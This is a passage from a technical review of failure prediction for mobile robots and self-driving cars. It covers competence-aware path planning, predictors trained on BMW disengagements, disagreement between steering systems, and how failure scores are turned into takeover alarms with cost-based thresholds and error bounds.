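These error rates are a poor measure of danger. An image counts as a failure if it contains a single false detection, such as a bike rack that the detector always mistook for a pedestrian, and this is weighted the same as missing a real person. On an empty street, a detector that correctly finds nobody adds neither a success nor a failure, so the record stays at its starting value and the car asks for a driver. This may explain some of the many needless denials.

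The decisions also changed far too often for a person to follow. In one setting with the neural network, the decision switched between car and driver every metre on average, roughly the distance between consecutive images. Gurău and colleagues left smoothing these decisions to future work. They used only recorded drives, so no driver had to respond to a request.

A place record also depends on the robot knowing where it is. *Blind-Wayfarer* (2025) raises this problem for robots that map their past collisions, because localisation is often unreliable in dense forest, where the vegetation looks the same everywhere and branches block the sensors. A place record also can't help in a building the robot has never entered.

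### A map with failure probabilities

Rabiee and colleagues' 2022 work on competence-aware path planning combined a memory of places with a predictor that works in new places. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020), by some of the same researchers, describes a related system that learned when a delivery robot or a self-driving car should act alone and when it should hand over to a human. That system needed a hand-made list of environmental features that might be linked to failure, while the 2022 system learns these features from camera images.

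The robot's map is a graph. Each node is a location, and each edge is a stretch of path from one location to the next, with an expected travel time and a probability of getting through. Rabiee and colleagues distinguish two classes of failure:

- A catastrophic failure ends the task even if a person helps. Examples are a collision, or a car stuck off the road.
- A non-catastrophic failure stops the robot until a person or another sensor intervenes, as when the robot halts in front of an obstacle that isn't there.

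They chose these classes because failures have a huge number of possible causes but few outcomes. A blank wall, a thin pole and a misjudged patch of ground can all lead to a collision, and the planner needs only to know how likely the collision is and how bad it would be.

The planner treats the trip as a stochastic shortest path problem, which means finding the choices with the lowest expected total cost when actions can fail. Crossing an edge takes the robot either to the next location or to a failure state. The cost is the travel time, plus a recovery cost if the robot fails.

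Suppose a robot can drive through a corridor in 30 seconds, but getting stuck delays it by another 300 seconds. If *p* is the probability of getting stuck, the expected time is 30 + 300*p* seconds, so a safe 60-second detour is better once *p* exceeds 10%. If the failure would instead be a collision, judged as bad as a 3,000-second delay, the detour is better once the probability of a collision exceeds 1%.

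A predicted failure here changes the plan, unlike an alarm on the forest drone, and the new probability of failure stays on the map for later trips.

### Two networks that must agree

Predicting a navigation failure directly from an image would require many examples of failure, and robots don't crash often enough to supply them. Perception errors are much more common, so Rabiee and colleagues split the problem in two. A network like IVOA's, trained on labels from a depth camera, predicts depth errors, and a second model learns which of these errors lead to navigation failures. The full procedure is as follows:

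1. Cut the left camera's image into patches of 70 × 70 pixels and estimate the probability of a depth error in each one. Keep the patches where it exceeds 50%.
2. Place these patches in their original positions on a blank image. The first network looks at all of them together and gives a probability for each class of failure. The software averages these probabilities over time.
3. Show the patches to the second network one at a time. It identifies patches that could cause each class of failure, and the software tracks them from frame to frame.
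4. Accept the first network's probability for a class only if the second network has found at least one patch that could cause it. Otherwise, set the probability to zero.

Blanking out the rest of the image makes it harder for the first network to memorise the training environment. Requiring both networks to agree should reduce false alarms, but it also discards a correct warning if only one network gives it. If the depth-error network in step 1 misses a problem, neither of the later networks receives it.

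To label the training data for the last two networks, a human operator signalled each navigation failure, and the software assigned that failure to all the suspect patches from a fixed period before it. This rule is crude because a harmless reflection in view just before a collision gets the same label as the wall the robot hit.

### Updating the map

Each edge starts with a small probability of failure, which the robot updates as it travels. Rabiee and colleagues use log-odds, where a probability *p* becomes log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *r* is the latest reading from the predictor, the update is

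lₜ = log(r/(1 − r)) + lₜ₋₁ − l₀

Here lₜ₋₁ is the previous log-odds of failure and l₀ is the starting log-odds. Each reading already includes the starting probability, so the formula subtracts l₀ to avoid counting it again with every update.

Suppose the starting probability is 0.01 and the predictor twice gives a reading of 0.7.

| Step | Calculation | Log-odds | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
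| Start | log(0.01/0.99) | −4.595 | 0.01 |
| First reading of 0.7 | 0.847 − 4.595 + 4.595 | 0.847 | 0.70 |
| Second reading of 0.7 | 0.847 + 0.847 + 4.595 | 6.289 | 0.998 |

The second reading has such a large effect because 0.7 is far above the starting value. The first reading raises the odds of failure from 1:99 to 7:3, a factor of 231. The second multiplies them by 231 again, to 539:1.

This is correct only if the readings are independent once we know whether the edge leads to failure, and in practice they often won't be. If the hypothetical delivery robot passes the same glass door twice in the same light, the same network will probably produce the same reading, right or wrong. The second reading adds almost no information, so the probability should stay near 0.70. The formula takes one reading per edge crossing, but the predictor runs five times a second. If the software counted every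 output as a separate reading, the robot could go from 1% to near certainty in a fifth of a second.

The error doesn't affect the decision to take the 60-second detour above, because a single reading of 0.7 is enough to justify that detour. But suppose the only alternative takes 260 seconds. At a probability of 0.70, the corridor's expected time is 240 seconds, so the robot should still try it. At 0.998, the expected time is 329 seconds, so the robot takes the slower alternative because it double-counted evidence.

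A false alarm can also be hard to undo. The software updates the map from camera images only when the predicted probability of some failure exceeds a small threshold, so an image with a lower probability leaves the old value in place. The planner also now avoids that edge, so the robot is less likely to return to it.

The formula also updates each class of failure separately, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1. After two readings that each give 0.5 for a collision and 0.45 for getting stuck, both probabilities would be above 0.98. A planner would have to rescale these values before using them.

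When the robot fails, the operator's signal goes into the same formula, as a reading with a fixed value. The map therefore combines predicted failures with real ones, and the robot can learn to avoid a place even if the predictor detected no problem there.

### Results in unfamiliar places

Rabiee and colleagues first tested the predictor in a simulated town that was not in its training data. A simulated car crossed each edge of the map 50 times, and the predictor correctly identified more than 70% of both classes of failure. Most of its mistakes involved causes that looked very different from the training examples.

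They then gave the robot random trips to complete and compared the planner with one based on earlier work by Lacerda and colleagues. That planner only counts past failures on each edge. The real robot, a wheeled Clearpath Husky with a pair of cameras, drove through a purpose-built maze of 60 square metres, then more than 1.5 kilometres around a whole floor of a building.

| Test | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed by counting failures |
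|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% |
| Maze, real robot | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Building floor, real robot | 20 | 100% | 80% |

On the real robot, the counting planner failed three tasks in the maze and four on the building floor, while the other planner failed none. If both planners were equally likely to fail, the counting planner would have all three maze failures about 11% of the time and all four building-floor failures about 5% of the time. It would have all seven only about 0.5% of the time, but this figure overstates the evidence because the robot meets the same obstacles repeatedly on trips through one building. Even 31 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%, using a 95% confidence limit.

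The simulation gives a better estimate of the effect's size. The published percentages imply 15 catastrophic and 63 non-catastrophic failures for a planner with no knowledge of failures, 6 and 11 for the counting planner, and 1 and 2 for the planner with failure prediction. Failure prediction therefore reduced total failures by 82% compared with counting, from 17 to 3.

The planner avoided 96% of failures, even though its predictor recognised just over 70% of failures in the first test. The planner can do better than the predictor because a robot often sees the same obstacle several times, and the map also records any failure the predictor missed.

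The comparison favours prediction in one respect: the counting planner starts every new environment with an empty memory and has to fail in a place before it can avoid it, while the predictor has already been trained elsewhere. This advantage is useful in a robot's first week in a new building. After a year, the counting planner would have recorded failures in most of the bad places too, and the gap should be much smaller.

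Avoiding failures didn't make the trips much longer. In the simulation, travel times were close to those of an ideal planner that knew the true failure probabilities, except when the robot entered a new area and had to change its route. In the maze, the robot with failure prediction was faster than the one with the counting planner, which lost time on recoveries. On the building floor, the two were about equal because nothing there caused non-catastrophic failures. The time comparisons between the two planners cover only tasks that both completed.

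Rabiee and colleagues also tested whether the depth-error network was needed. They trained a single network, similar to the one on the forest drone, to predict navigation failures directly from the full image. It did about as well as their predictor in the training environment, but much worse in a new one. This suggests that it had learned to recognize the dangerous places by their appearance without learning what made them dangerous.

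The test does not completely isolate the cause, because the full system also had the depth camera's labels, a second network to confirm each warning, and averaging over time, all of which the single network lacked. The test also measured only how well each system predicted failures in simulation, so it doesn't show how many more trips a real robot would complete.

### Predicted risk in later planners

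Later planners use similar predictions for more immediate decisions. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) estimates how well a perception model is likely to handle each region of the image. Its path planner chooses trajectories that avoid regions the model is likely to handle poorly. If no trajectory is safe, the vehicle backs up slightly and turns away. Unlike the 2022 system, it doesn't need a map of the building to respond to an unfamiliar object directly ahead.

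*Learned Perceptive Forward Dynamics Model for Safe and Platform-aware Robotic Navigation* (2025) measures how much predicted failure risk helps planning. A learned model predicts where planned movements would take the robot and how likely they are to end in failure. Removing the failure risk reduced planning success by 2.5% in the paper's 2D environments and 4.6% in its 3D ones. Including it kept paths about the same length but made them take longer. The gains in success are much smaller than in the maze, perhaps because the model still took the terrain's shape into account, so the robot could avoid many dangers without a separate risk score.

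### DARPA's competency programme

Some of this research had military funding. In January 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme (CAML) in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*. The programme aimed to develop learning systems that continuously assess their own performance and report it in terms people can understand. In DARPA's example, a passenger chooses between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. The passenger needs to know both the accuracy and the amount of experience behind it, for the same reason that Gurău and colleagues stored a distribution for each place instead of a single success rate.

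According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, the first four contractors were SRI International, Raytheon BBN, Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and BAE Systems. Their contracts totalled $20.9 million. The plan was for three years of research and one year of demonstrations on military platforms. DARPA's programme page now lists CAML as complete.

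Competence-aware path planning also belongs to this programme. Rabiee and colleagues acknowledge DARPA contract HR001120C0031, the same number that Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* gives for a CAML project with the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. In June 2020, UT Austin announced that its robotics laboratory would study how robots can model the competence of their perception in new environments.

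*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), published by BAE Systems, describes a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The car had to manoeuvre if anything was within 8 metres. Planer and Sierchio generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. The company planned to extend the method to drone swarms.

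The competency system groups the images into conditions that affect the network's performance, such as darkness. It also groups the network's activation patterns into what Planer and Sierchio call strategies. If the network normally uses one strategy in the dark but now uses one it has previously used only in sunshine, its distance estimate is suspect. This resembles the method described earlier that stores activation patterns, but the competency system also checks whether a familiar pattern fits the current conditions.

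The system identified more than 95% of the relevant conditions and predicted the network's strategy correctly 90% of the time. Its performance estimates scored 80% with a simple summary of the conditions and 99% with the full description. None of these figures is a recall or false positive rate for missed obstacles, so they don't show how often the system would have prevented a collision.

The rule for intervening is also unclear. Planer and Sierchio write that the system suggests an alternative when the network's chance of failure is above 99%, which would let the car continue towards an obstacle it had a 90% chance of misjudging. They may have meant a chance of failure above 1%, since their example of an operator's requirement is that the network detects 99% of obstacles in time.

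## Predicting when a self-driving car will need a human

Gurău and colleagues used a pedestrian detector's past performance at each place to decide where a car should ask a human to take over. Other researchers train failure predictors on past takeovers, called disengagements. Self-driving test cars rarely crash, because a safety driver steps in first, but they produce thousands of disengagements. A predictor can learn from the seconds before each one without anyone identifying which part of the car was at fault.

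### Disengagements as labels

Kuhn treats a disengagement as a failure of the whole driving system. An automatic disengagement happens when the car breaks one of its own safety rules, such as a minimum distance to other vehicles or a minimum confidence in the objects it has detected. In a manual disengagement, the safety driver judges the situation unsafe and takes control. Manual disengagements are more valuable as training examples because the car would otherwise have kept driving. They also cost almost nothing to collect, since test drives need a safety driver anyway.

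These labels don't show what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. A cautious driver may take over at a junction that the car would have crossed without trouble, and the recording then gets the same label as a near-collision. Kuhn accepts that not every disengagement would have led to a crash. A predictor trained on such labels therefore learns the habits of safety drivers along with the weaknesses of the car. Conversely, if the car does something dangerous and the driver doesn't notice, the recording counts as successful driving.

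Takeovers by ordinary owners are even harder to interpret. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews with Tesla users, some of whom switched the automation off because they enjoy driving. Others did so because its behaviour left them frustrated, stressed or embarrassed, or because they thought it would annoy other people on the road. The car also switched the automation off when its steering-wheel sensors indicated that the driver was not paying attention, which is unrelated to whether it could have handled the next stretch of road. A company that wanted to train on its customers' takeovers would first have to sort them by cause.

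### How long drivers need

Seconds of warning matter most at Level 3 on the automation scale defined by the engineering body SAE. A Level 3 driver can read or watch a film but must take over when the car signals, whereas a Level 2 driver must watch the road all the time.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate action. Researchers usually count the driver as having acted once the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collects 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of which used driving simulators. According to Liang and colleagues, these times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

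The range is so wide partly because drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In a review by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers with a time budget of 3 seconds took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues also found that drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect.

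Takeovers recorded by manufacturers look quicker. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four companies, compiled by Favarò and colleagues (2019), in which the company averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably professionals who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are most at risk. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2018), young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long upper tail, about one driver in 20 would have needed more than 7 seconds. But the situation was not urgent, so some of them may have taken their time.

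Drivers may start steering before they have full control, and Gurău and colleagues noted that they can take up to 40 seconds to steady the car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues cite one review in which less than 7 seconds was considered too short for a fully distracted driver, and another in which 10 seconds was judged adequate.

A takeover request can also come too early. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond what the driver needs, but get worse again if it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. They propose setting the budget separately for each takeover, as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. If a driver who is reading is likely to need 4 seconds and the buffer is 3, the request should come 7 seconds before the car reaches its limit. The car therefore has to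 predict both how likely it is to reach that limit and when.

### Six months of BMW test drives

Developers do not usually publish recordings of disengagements, according to Kuhn. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues wrote in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2020) that no public data on real disengagements existed. The team, at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), got its recordings from BMW, whose development cars were driving themselves on public roads with a safety driver at the wheel. Their paper used three months of data. Kuhn's 2022 dissertation used six months, recorded on motorways and city streets around Munich in snow, rain, fog and sun.

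The six months contained 2,549 disengagements. Kuhn labelled the 10 seconds before each one as failure. He drew the same number of 10-second sequences at random from driving without a disengagement and labelled them as success. Together, the sequences add up to about 14 hours of driving.

Kuhn built a separate model for each of three kinds of input, and all three treat the car's driving software as a black box. The models make ten predictions a second, and each prediction uses three seconds of data. In a 10-second sequence that ends with a disengagement, the earliest prediction therefore comes seven seconds before the disengagement.

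The vehicle-state model feeds the car's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn into a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. Kuhn tried windows of one to five seconds. Three seconds worked best, with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 69.5% for one second. Removing any of the five measurements lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

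For the image model, Kuhn took four greyscale images from the front camera, one second apart, and subtracted each from the next. Anything that stays the same comes out close to zero, while a car cutting in from the side stands out. Kuhn combined the three difference images as the red, green and blue channels of a single picture, so that a standard image classifier could process it. Like the forest drone's image network, the best classifier, ResNet50, was pretrained on ImageNet. Kuhn retrained only its last ten layers.

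The planned-path model reads the route that the car intends to drive over the next three seconds, given as 30 points and updated ten times a second. Suppose a car is approaching an obstacle, and its software plans to pass on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. The car may still be driving in a straight line, but the changing plans already show that something is wrong. In the BMW recordings, planned paths bent by about 25 degrees on average during uneventful driving, and by more than 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement. (These figures are presumably totals for the whole path. The dissertation's formula makes them averages over 28 points, which would have the car planning to drive in circles.)

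Some of the early recordings lacked planned paths, so Kuhn added another month of driving, which brought the number of disengagements to 2,624. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, the conference paper on this model, also reports more than 2,600.

Kuhn averages the three models' probabilities with equal weight. For example, if the state model gives 0.4, the image model 0.8 and the path model 0.6, the combined probability is 0.6. Kuhn then averages the combined predictions over the last three seconds, which removes brief spikes but also delays the alarm. If the combined probability jumped from 0.1 to 0.9, the smoothed value would take about 1.5 seconds to pass 0.5, and a car at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time.

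Keeping the models separate until the end shows which input triggered the alarm. Kuhn suggests that this could help a remote operator, who has to understand the scene quickly from a video link.

### Accuracy of the disengagement predictors

The figures below come from the larger set of 2,624 disengagements. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, averaged over both kinds of sequence and over all moments from seven seconds before the end.

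| Input | Accuracy | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% | 4 ms |
| Planned paths | 79.6% | 6 ms |
| Images | 85.1% | 60 ms |
| State and paths | 81.1% | 10 ms |
| State and images | 88.2% | 63 ms |
| Images and paths | 88.8% | 65 ms |
| All three | 89.1% | 69 ms |

Images were the best single input, and adding either of the others helped considerably. Using all three was only 0.3 percentage points better than using images and paths, a difference of one or two test sequences out of about 520.

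The combined model flagged over 86% of failures seven seconds before disengagement, with a false positive rate below 15%. An earlier version in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer et al., 2020) used only vehicle state and images, and had a false positive rate of 20% at a similar accuracy. The test set had about 260 disengagements, so a 95% confidence interval for the 86% is roughly 81% to 90%.

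Planned paths gave better early warnings than vehicle state, but vehicle state was slightly better in the last three seconds. This makes sense, because a change of plan takes time to affect how the car moves.

All of these results come from recordings that Kuhn classified after the drives. BMW's cars drove on public roads, but no driver received a warning and no car acted on one. The dissertation lists running the predictor in a vehicle as future work. TUM's press release, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, describes a test with these cars, which could give the impression that the system was warning drivers during the drives.

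### What the BMW test leaves open

Kuhn used 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. The test set consisted of whole 10-second sequences, so overlapping windows from one disengagement should not appear in both the training and test sets. But the dissertation does not mention separating the data by drive, route or date. If BMW's cars disengaged several times at the same roadworks, sequences from those roadworks could be in both sets, and the image model could score well by recognising the location. Holding out the last month of driving, or one district of Munich, would show how much this affects the results.

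The choice of successful sequences may also have made the task easier. Kuhn drew them at random, and on average the car was driving noticeably faster in them than before a disengagement. The state model seems to have relied on this difference in speed. The disengagements it missed happened at speeds more than 50% higher than those it caught, and its false alarms came at about half the speed of the successful sequences it classified correctly. A model could score well on this test by telling slow city traffic from an open road. It would be harder to tell a disengagement at a junction from an uneventful pass through the same junction at the same speed, but that is closer to what a driver needs to know.

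The combined model was almost as accurate seven seconds ahead as it was at the end. This would be impressive if the model detects trouble early, but it may mostly recognise difficult places. Kuhn and colleagues describe the image model as good at detecting "generally challenging situations such as crowded intersections". An alarm for such situations might already have been on for half a minute, which the test could not show because each sequence lasts only 10 seconds. Such an alarm would also not identify the moment of failure, which Liang and colleagues' adaptive time budget requires.

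All of these results count automatic and manual disengagements equally, so they do not show how many of the failures the car would have missed were among the 86%. Kuhn suggests separating the two in future work. Half of the test sequences ended in a disengagement. Disengagements are far rarer in ordinary driving, so most alarms there could be false.

### Disagreement between two steering systems

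In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) ran a second steering system alongside the car's own and treated disagreement between the two as a warning. They did not train their predictor on disengagements.

They first tested the idea on photographs with two standard image classifiers, which gave different labels to 23.3% of the images. The main classifier's five best guesses were all wrong for 8.0% of the images. That share would fall to 2.8% if a person correctly resolved every disagreement, but only to 6.2% if the person instead checked the same number of randomly chosen images. The remaining 2.8% were images on which both classifiers gave the same wrong answer, a kind of error that ensembles also miss.

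On the road, the main system was the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot. The second was a neural network that predicted the steering angle from up to a second of video. Fridman and colleagues had recorded 420 hours of Autopilot driving in 16 Teslas, including 6,500 disengagements. They calculated the disagreement as

D = Σ |a − b|

where a and b are the two steering angles, limited to 10 degrees either way and divided by 10. The sum covers one second, or 30 video frames, so D can range from 0 to 60. The best threshold was 10, which corresponds to an average difference of about 3.3 degrees.

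At this threshold, the method was 90.4% accurate. According to the body of the paper, the test covered all the disengagements, and the figure is 100% minus the average of the two error rates, 9.6%. It is therefore an accuracy on evenly sampled data, like Kuhn's 89.1%. The abstract instead presents it as a recall, with the method predicting 90.4% of the disengagements that human annotators had labelled as challenging.

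Fridman and colleagues took their one-second windows from a period that began five seconds before each disengagement and ended one second after it, so the accuracy they report is also not the accuracy five seconds ahead, although Kuhn cites it that way. In some windows, the driver may already have been turning the wheel, which would produce a large disagreement by itself. Classifying those windows correctly is closer to detecting a takeover than to predicting one.

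The two systems were less independent than the name "arguing machines" suggests, because the second network learned to steer from recordings of Autopilot. If Autopilot regularly drifted too close to the edge of a lane, the network could learn to do the same, and the two systems would not disagree. But Autopilot's steering was a convenient source of training data, and the method needs no access to Tesla's software.

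When Kuhn applied the method to the BMW recordings, its accuracy was only 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. His steering network had at most seven hours of training data, though its average steering error was similar to the original's. The roads probably matter more. Kuhn describes Autopilot as a motorway system, and on a motorway there is usually only one sensible way to steer. At a city junction, a network that isn't given the route may turn left while the car correctly goes straight on, and this disagreement doesn't indicate a failure. Kuhn's own models were also trained on BMW's disengagements, so the comparison mainly shows that recorded failures are useful for training.

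Fridman and colleagues fitted a Tesla Model S with a camera, a small computer and a 23-inch screen, which showed a message when the two systems disagreed. The delay from camera to screen was under 200 milliseconds. They say that during a demonstration in the evening rush hour, the system appeared to work reliably and helped to warn the driver of difficult situations several times. They give no count of correct warnings, false alarms or misses. The car did nothing in response to a disagreement, so the benefit depended on the driver looking at the screen.

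### Departures from human driving

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, needed neither a self-driving car nor any disengagements. They trained a network to predict a human driver's speed and steering angle from video, and counted a failure whenever its output was too far from what the human did:

g = 1 if |A − Â| ≥ Tₐ or |S − Ŝ| ≥ Tₛ, and 0 otherwise

Here A and S are the human's steering angle and speed, Â and Ŝ are the network's predictions, and Tₐ and Tₛ are the limits. With limits of 10 degrees and 5 km/h, for example, a prediction of 44 km/h when the human is driving at 50 km/h counts as a failure. A second network with nearly the same design learned to predict whether g would be 1 at any moment in the next two seconds.

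The data consisted of about 150,000 short sequences from a car in Switzerland. Hecker and colleagues used one third to train the driving network, another to train the failure predictor and the last to test both. Kuhn's segmentation work later used a similar split.

To measure the benefit, they assumed that a human would drive for a fixed share of the time and compared handing over at regular intervals with handing over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk. They report the difference as a "safety gain", which reaches 349.9% for the loosest limits when the human drives 40% of the time. The figures make sense if the gain compares the failures that remain, but not if it is the increase in failures avoided. Regular handovers would avoid 40% of failures, and an increase of 349.9% would bring that to an impossible 180%. On the first reading, the shares of failures that remain are as follows.

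| Share of time the human drives | Regular intervals | Predictor, limits of 5° and 2 km/h | Predictor, limits of 7° and 3 km/h | Predictor, limits of 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 63% | 46% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | 28% | 13% |

The predictor did better with looser limits. Hecker and colleagues suggest that under the tightest limits, many "failures" were noise in how people hold the wheel and the pedal. The predictor also beat a method that used dropout to estimate the driving network's uncertainty.

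A departure from human driving is an even less reliable label than a disengagement. The driving network had no route to follow, so at a junction it could be counted as wrong because the human chose to turn. Hecker and colleagues acknowledge this, and the network failed most often at junctions. The predictor may therefore have learned to recognise places with more than one way to go, many of which would pose no particular difficulty for a car with a navigation system.

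The driving network also never controlled the car. At each step, it received the human's actual speed and steering angle from the previous second, so its mistakes could not build up. A steering error of 2 degrees is within all three sets of limits, but if the network were steering and the error persisted, the car would drift out of its lane.

The two-second horizon is the other obstacle to using this predictor for handovers. Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate movement, and the predicted failure can come at any point within the two seconds. The calculation of the benefit assumes that the human takes over instantly and never makes a mistake.

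## From failure score to alarm

Kuhn's disengagement predictor outputs ten scores a second, but a driver needs a clear signal of whether to take over. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm whenever the score crosses a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. The forest drone's threshold was 0.5. For the vehicle-state model, Kuhn lowered it to 0.45, because a missed failure is more dangerous in traffic than a false alarm. The model then flagged 80% of disengagements.

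### Smoothing and the delay it causes

A pothole can jolt the steering and push a single score over the threshold. Kuhn's three-second average covers 30 scores, so one score of 0.9 among 29 scores of 0.1 raises the average only to 0.13. Smoothing raised the vehicle-state model's accuracy from 75.9% to 78.2%. Smoothing changed accuracy by less than a percentage point in versions with shorter or longer windows.

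The cost is lead time. If the score jumps from *a* to *b* and stays there, an average over *H* seconds crosses the threshold τ after

H(τ − a)/(b − a) seconds.

With Kuhn's average and a threshold of 0.5, the alarm comes 1.5 seconds after the score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, as in the earlier example, but 2.4 seconds after a jump from 0.1 to 0.6. Smoothing therefore delays weak warnings the most. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 shortens the 1.5-second delay to 1.3 seconds.

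Giving recent scores more weight shortens the delay. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this over a window of 50 samples in a monitor for two-armed robots. If the weights fall linearly from the newest sample to the oldest, the average crosses 0.5 about 15 samples after the jump from 0.1 to 0.9, compared with 25 for a plain average. But the newest sample then has about twice the weight it has in a plain average, so a stray score also moves the result more.

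Kuhn's results for predicting failure seven seconds ahead leave out most of this delay because they come from the first score in each test sequence, which has no earlier scores to average. In a car that had been driving for an hour, the average would still include scores from before the trouble began.

Detection time alone can also make an alarm look better than it is. A detector that sounds at the start of every run has a perfect detection time, and one that flags only a few obvious failures can look fast. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) therefore uses a measure that combines detection time with balanced accuracy. This measure equals balanced accuracy only if the detector raises all its correct alarms at the first step, and is lower otherwise.

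### Rare failures and false alarms

In Kuhn's test, where half of the sequences ended in a disengagement, a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of about 15% meant that about 85% of the combined model's alarms were correct. Now suppose that a car fails once an hour, and divide the hour into 360 windows of ten seconds. One window ends in failure and 359 do not. The predictor gives 0.86 correct alarms an hour on average, and 0.15 × 359, or about 54, false ones. Its precision is

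0.86 / (0.86 + 53.85) ≈ 1.6%.

The table shows how far the false positive rate would have to fall if recall stayed at 86%.

| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 54 | 1.6% |
| 5% | 18 | 4.6% |
| 1% | 3.6 | 19% |
| 0.24% | 0.86 | 50% |

Reaching 0.24% at the same recall would require a much better predictor, because raising the threshold alone would lower recall.

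This illustration uses an invented failure rate. Kuhn's 15% describes single moments, so the share of ten-second windows with at least one false alarm would probably be higher. False alarms in neighbouring windows also tend to cluster, because whatever triggers one usually stays in view for a while. If each false alarm lasted six windows, the driver would notice nine separate false alarms an hour instead of 54, but would still get less than one useful warning.

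### Choosing a threshold from costs

If a missed failure costs M, a needless stop costs S, and the probability of failure is *p*, stopping is the better choice when

p > S/(S + M).

This is the Oxford group's stop-or-go rule with a penalty for each kind of mistake. Suppose a needless stop delays a delivery robot by one minute and a missed failure delays it by 60 minutes. The robot should then stop whenever the probability of failure exceeds 1/61, or about 1.6%.

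However, a score is not necessarily a probability. If a predictor is trained on equal numbers of failures and successes, a score of 0.9 means 9 to 1 odds of failure only if the two are also equally common in operation. With one failure in 360 windows, the odds are 9 to 359, a probability of about 2.4%. The robot's 1.6% threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.86. At this failure rate, Kuhn's threshold of 0.45 would be right only if a missed failure were about 440 times as bad as a false alarm.

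The conversion also depends on the scores being accurate probabilities on the balanced data, which training can help with. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) added a calibration term to the training of a model that predicts the risk of a robot's proposed actions. In simulation, this reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.5 without making the model worse at telling risky actions from safe ones.

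Engineers can also choose the threshold by measuring the cost of several settings on held-out recordings. The figures below are for the delivery robot, with one failure an hour. The rates for the low threshold are Kuhn's, and the others are invented. The example assumes that a correct alarm prevents the failure and costs nothing.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Minutes lost to false alarms | Minutes lost to missed failures | Total per hour |
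|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms | 0% | 0% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Low | 86% | 15% | 54 | 8 | 62 |
| Medium | 70% | 4% | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| High | 40% | 0.5% | 2 | 36 | 38 |

The medium threshold is best, and the low one is slightly worse than having no predictor. If a missed failure instead led to 600 minutes of lost time, the low threshold would be best, with 138 minutes lost per hour compared with 194 for the medium one.

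### A predictor with a proven error bound

A threshold that works on recordings may do worse in new places. In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) trained a failure predictor by minimising a proven upper limit on its error in new environments. Their method works even if the robot's control policy is a black box.

Each run counts as one data point. The predictor is wrong if it raises any alarm during a successful run, or raises none before the failure in a failed run. Frames within a run are strongly correlated, but this does not matter as long as the runs are independent.

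The method trains a probability distribution over neural networks rather than a single network. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments, the expected error in a new environment is at most

training error + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

Here N is the number of training environments and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before training. The more a predictor changes to fit the training data, the looser its bound. With N at 10,000 and δ at 1%, the second term is 2.2 percentage points if KL is 0 and 3.2 points if KL is 10. This is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

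For the drone experiment, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a starting distribution on 10,000 simulated environments.
2. Adjust it on another 10,000 to minimise the bound, using a smooth substitute for the error, which otherwise jumps between right and wrong.
3. Compute the bound with the actual error.
4. Draw one network from the distribution and use it as the predictor.

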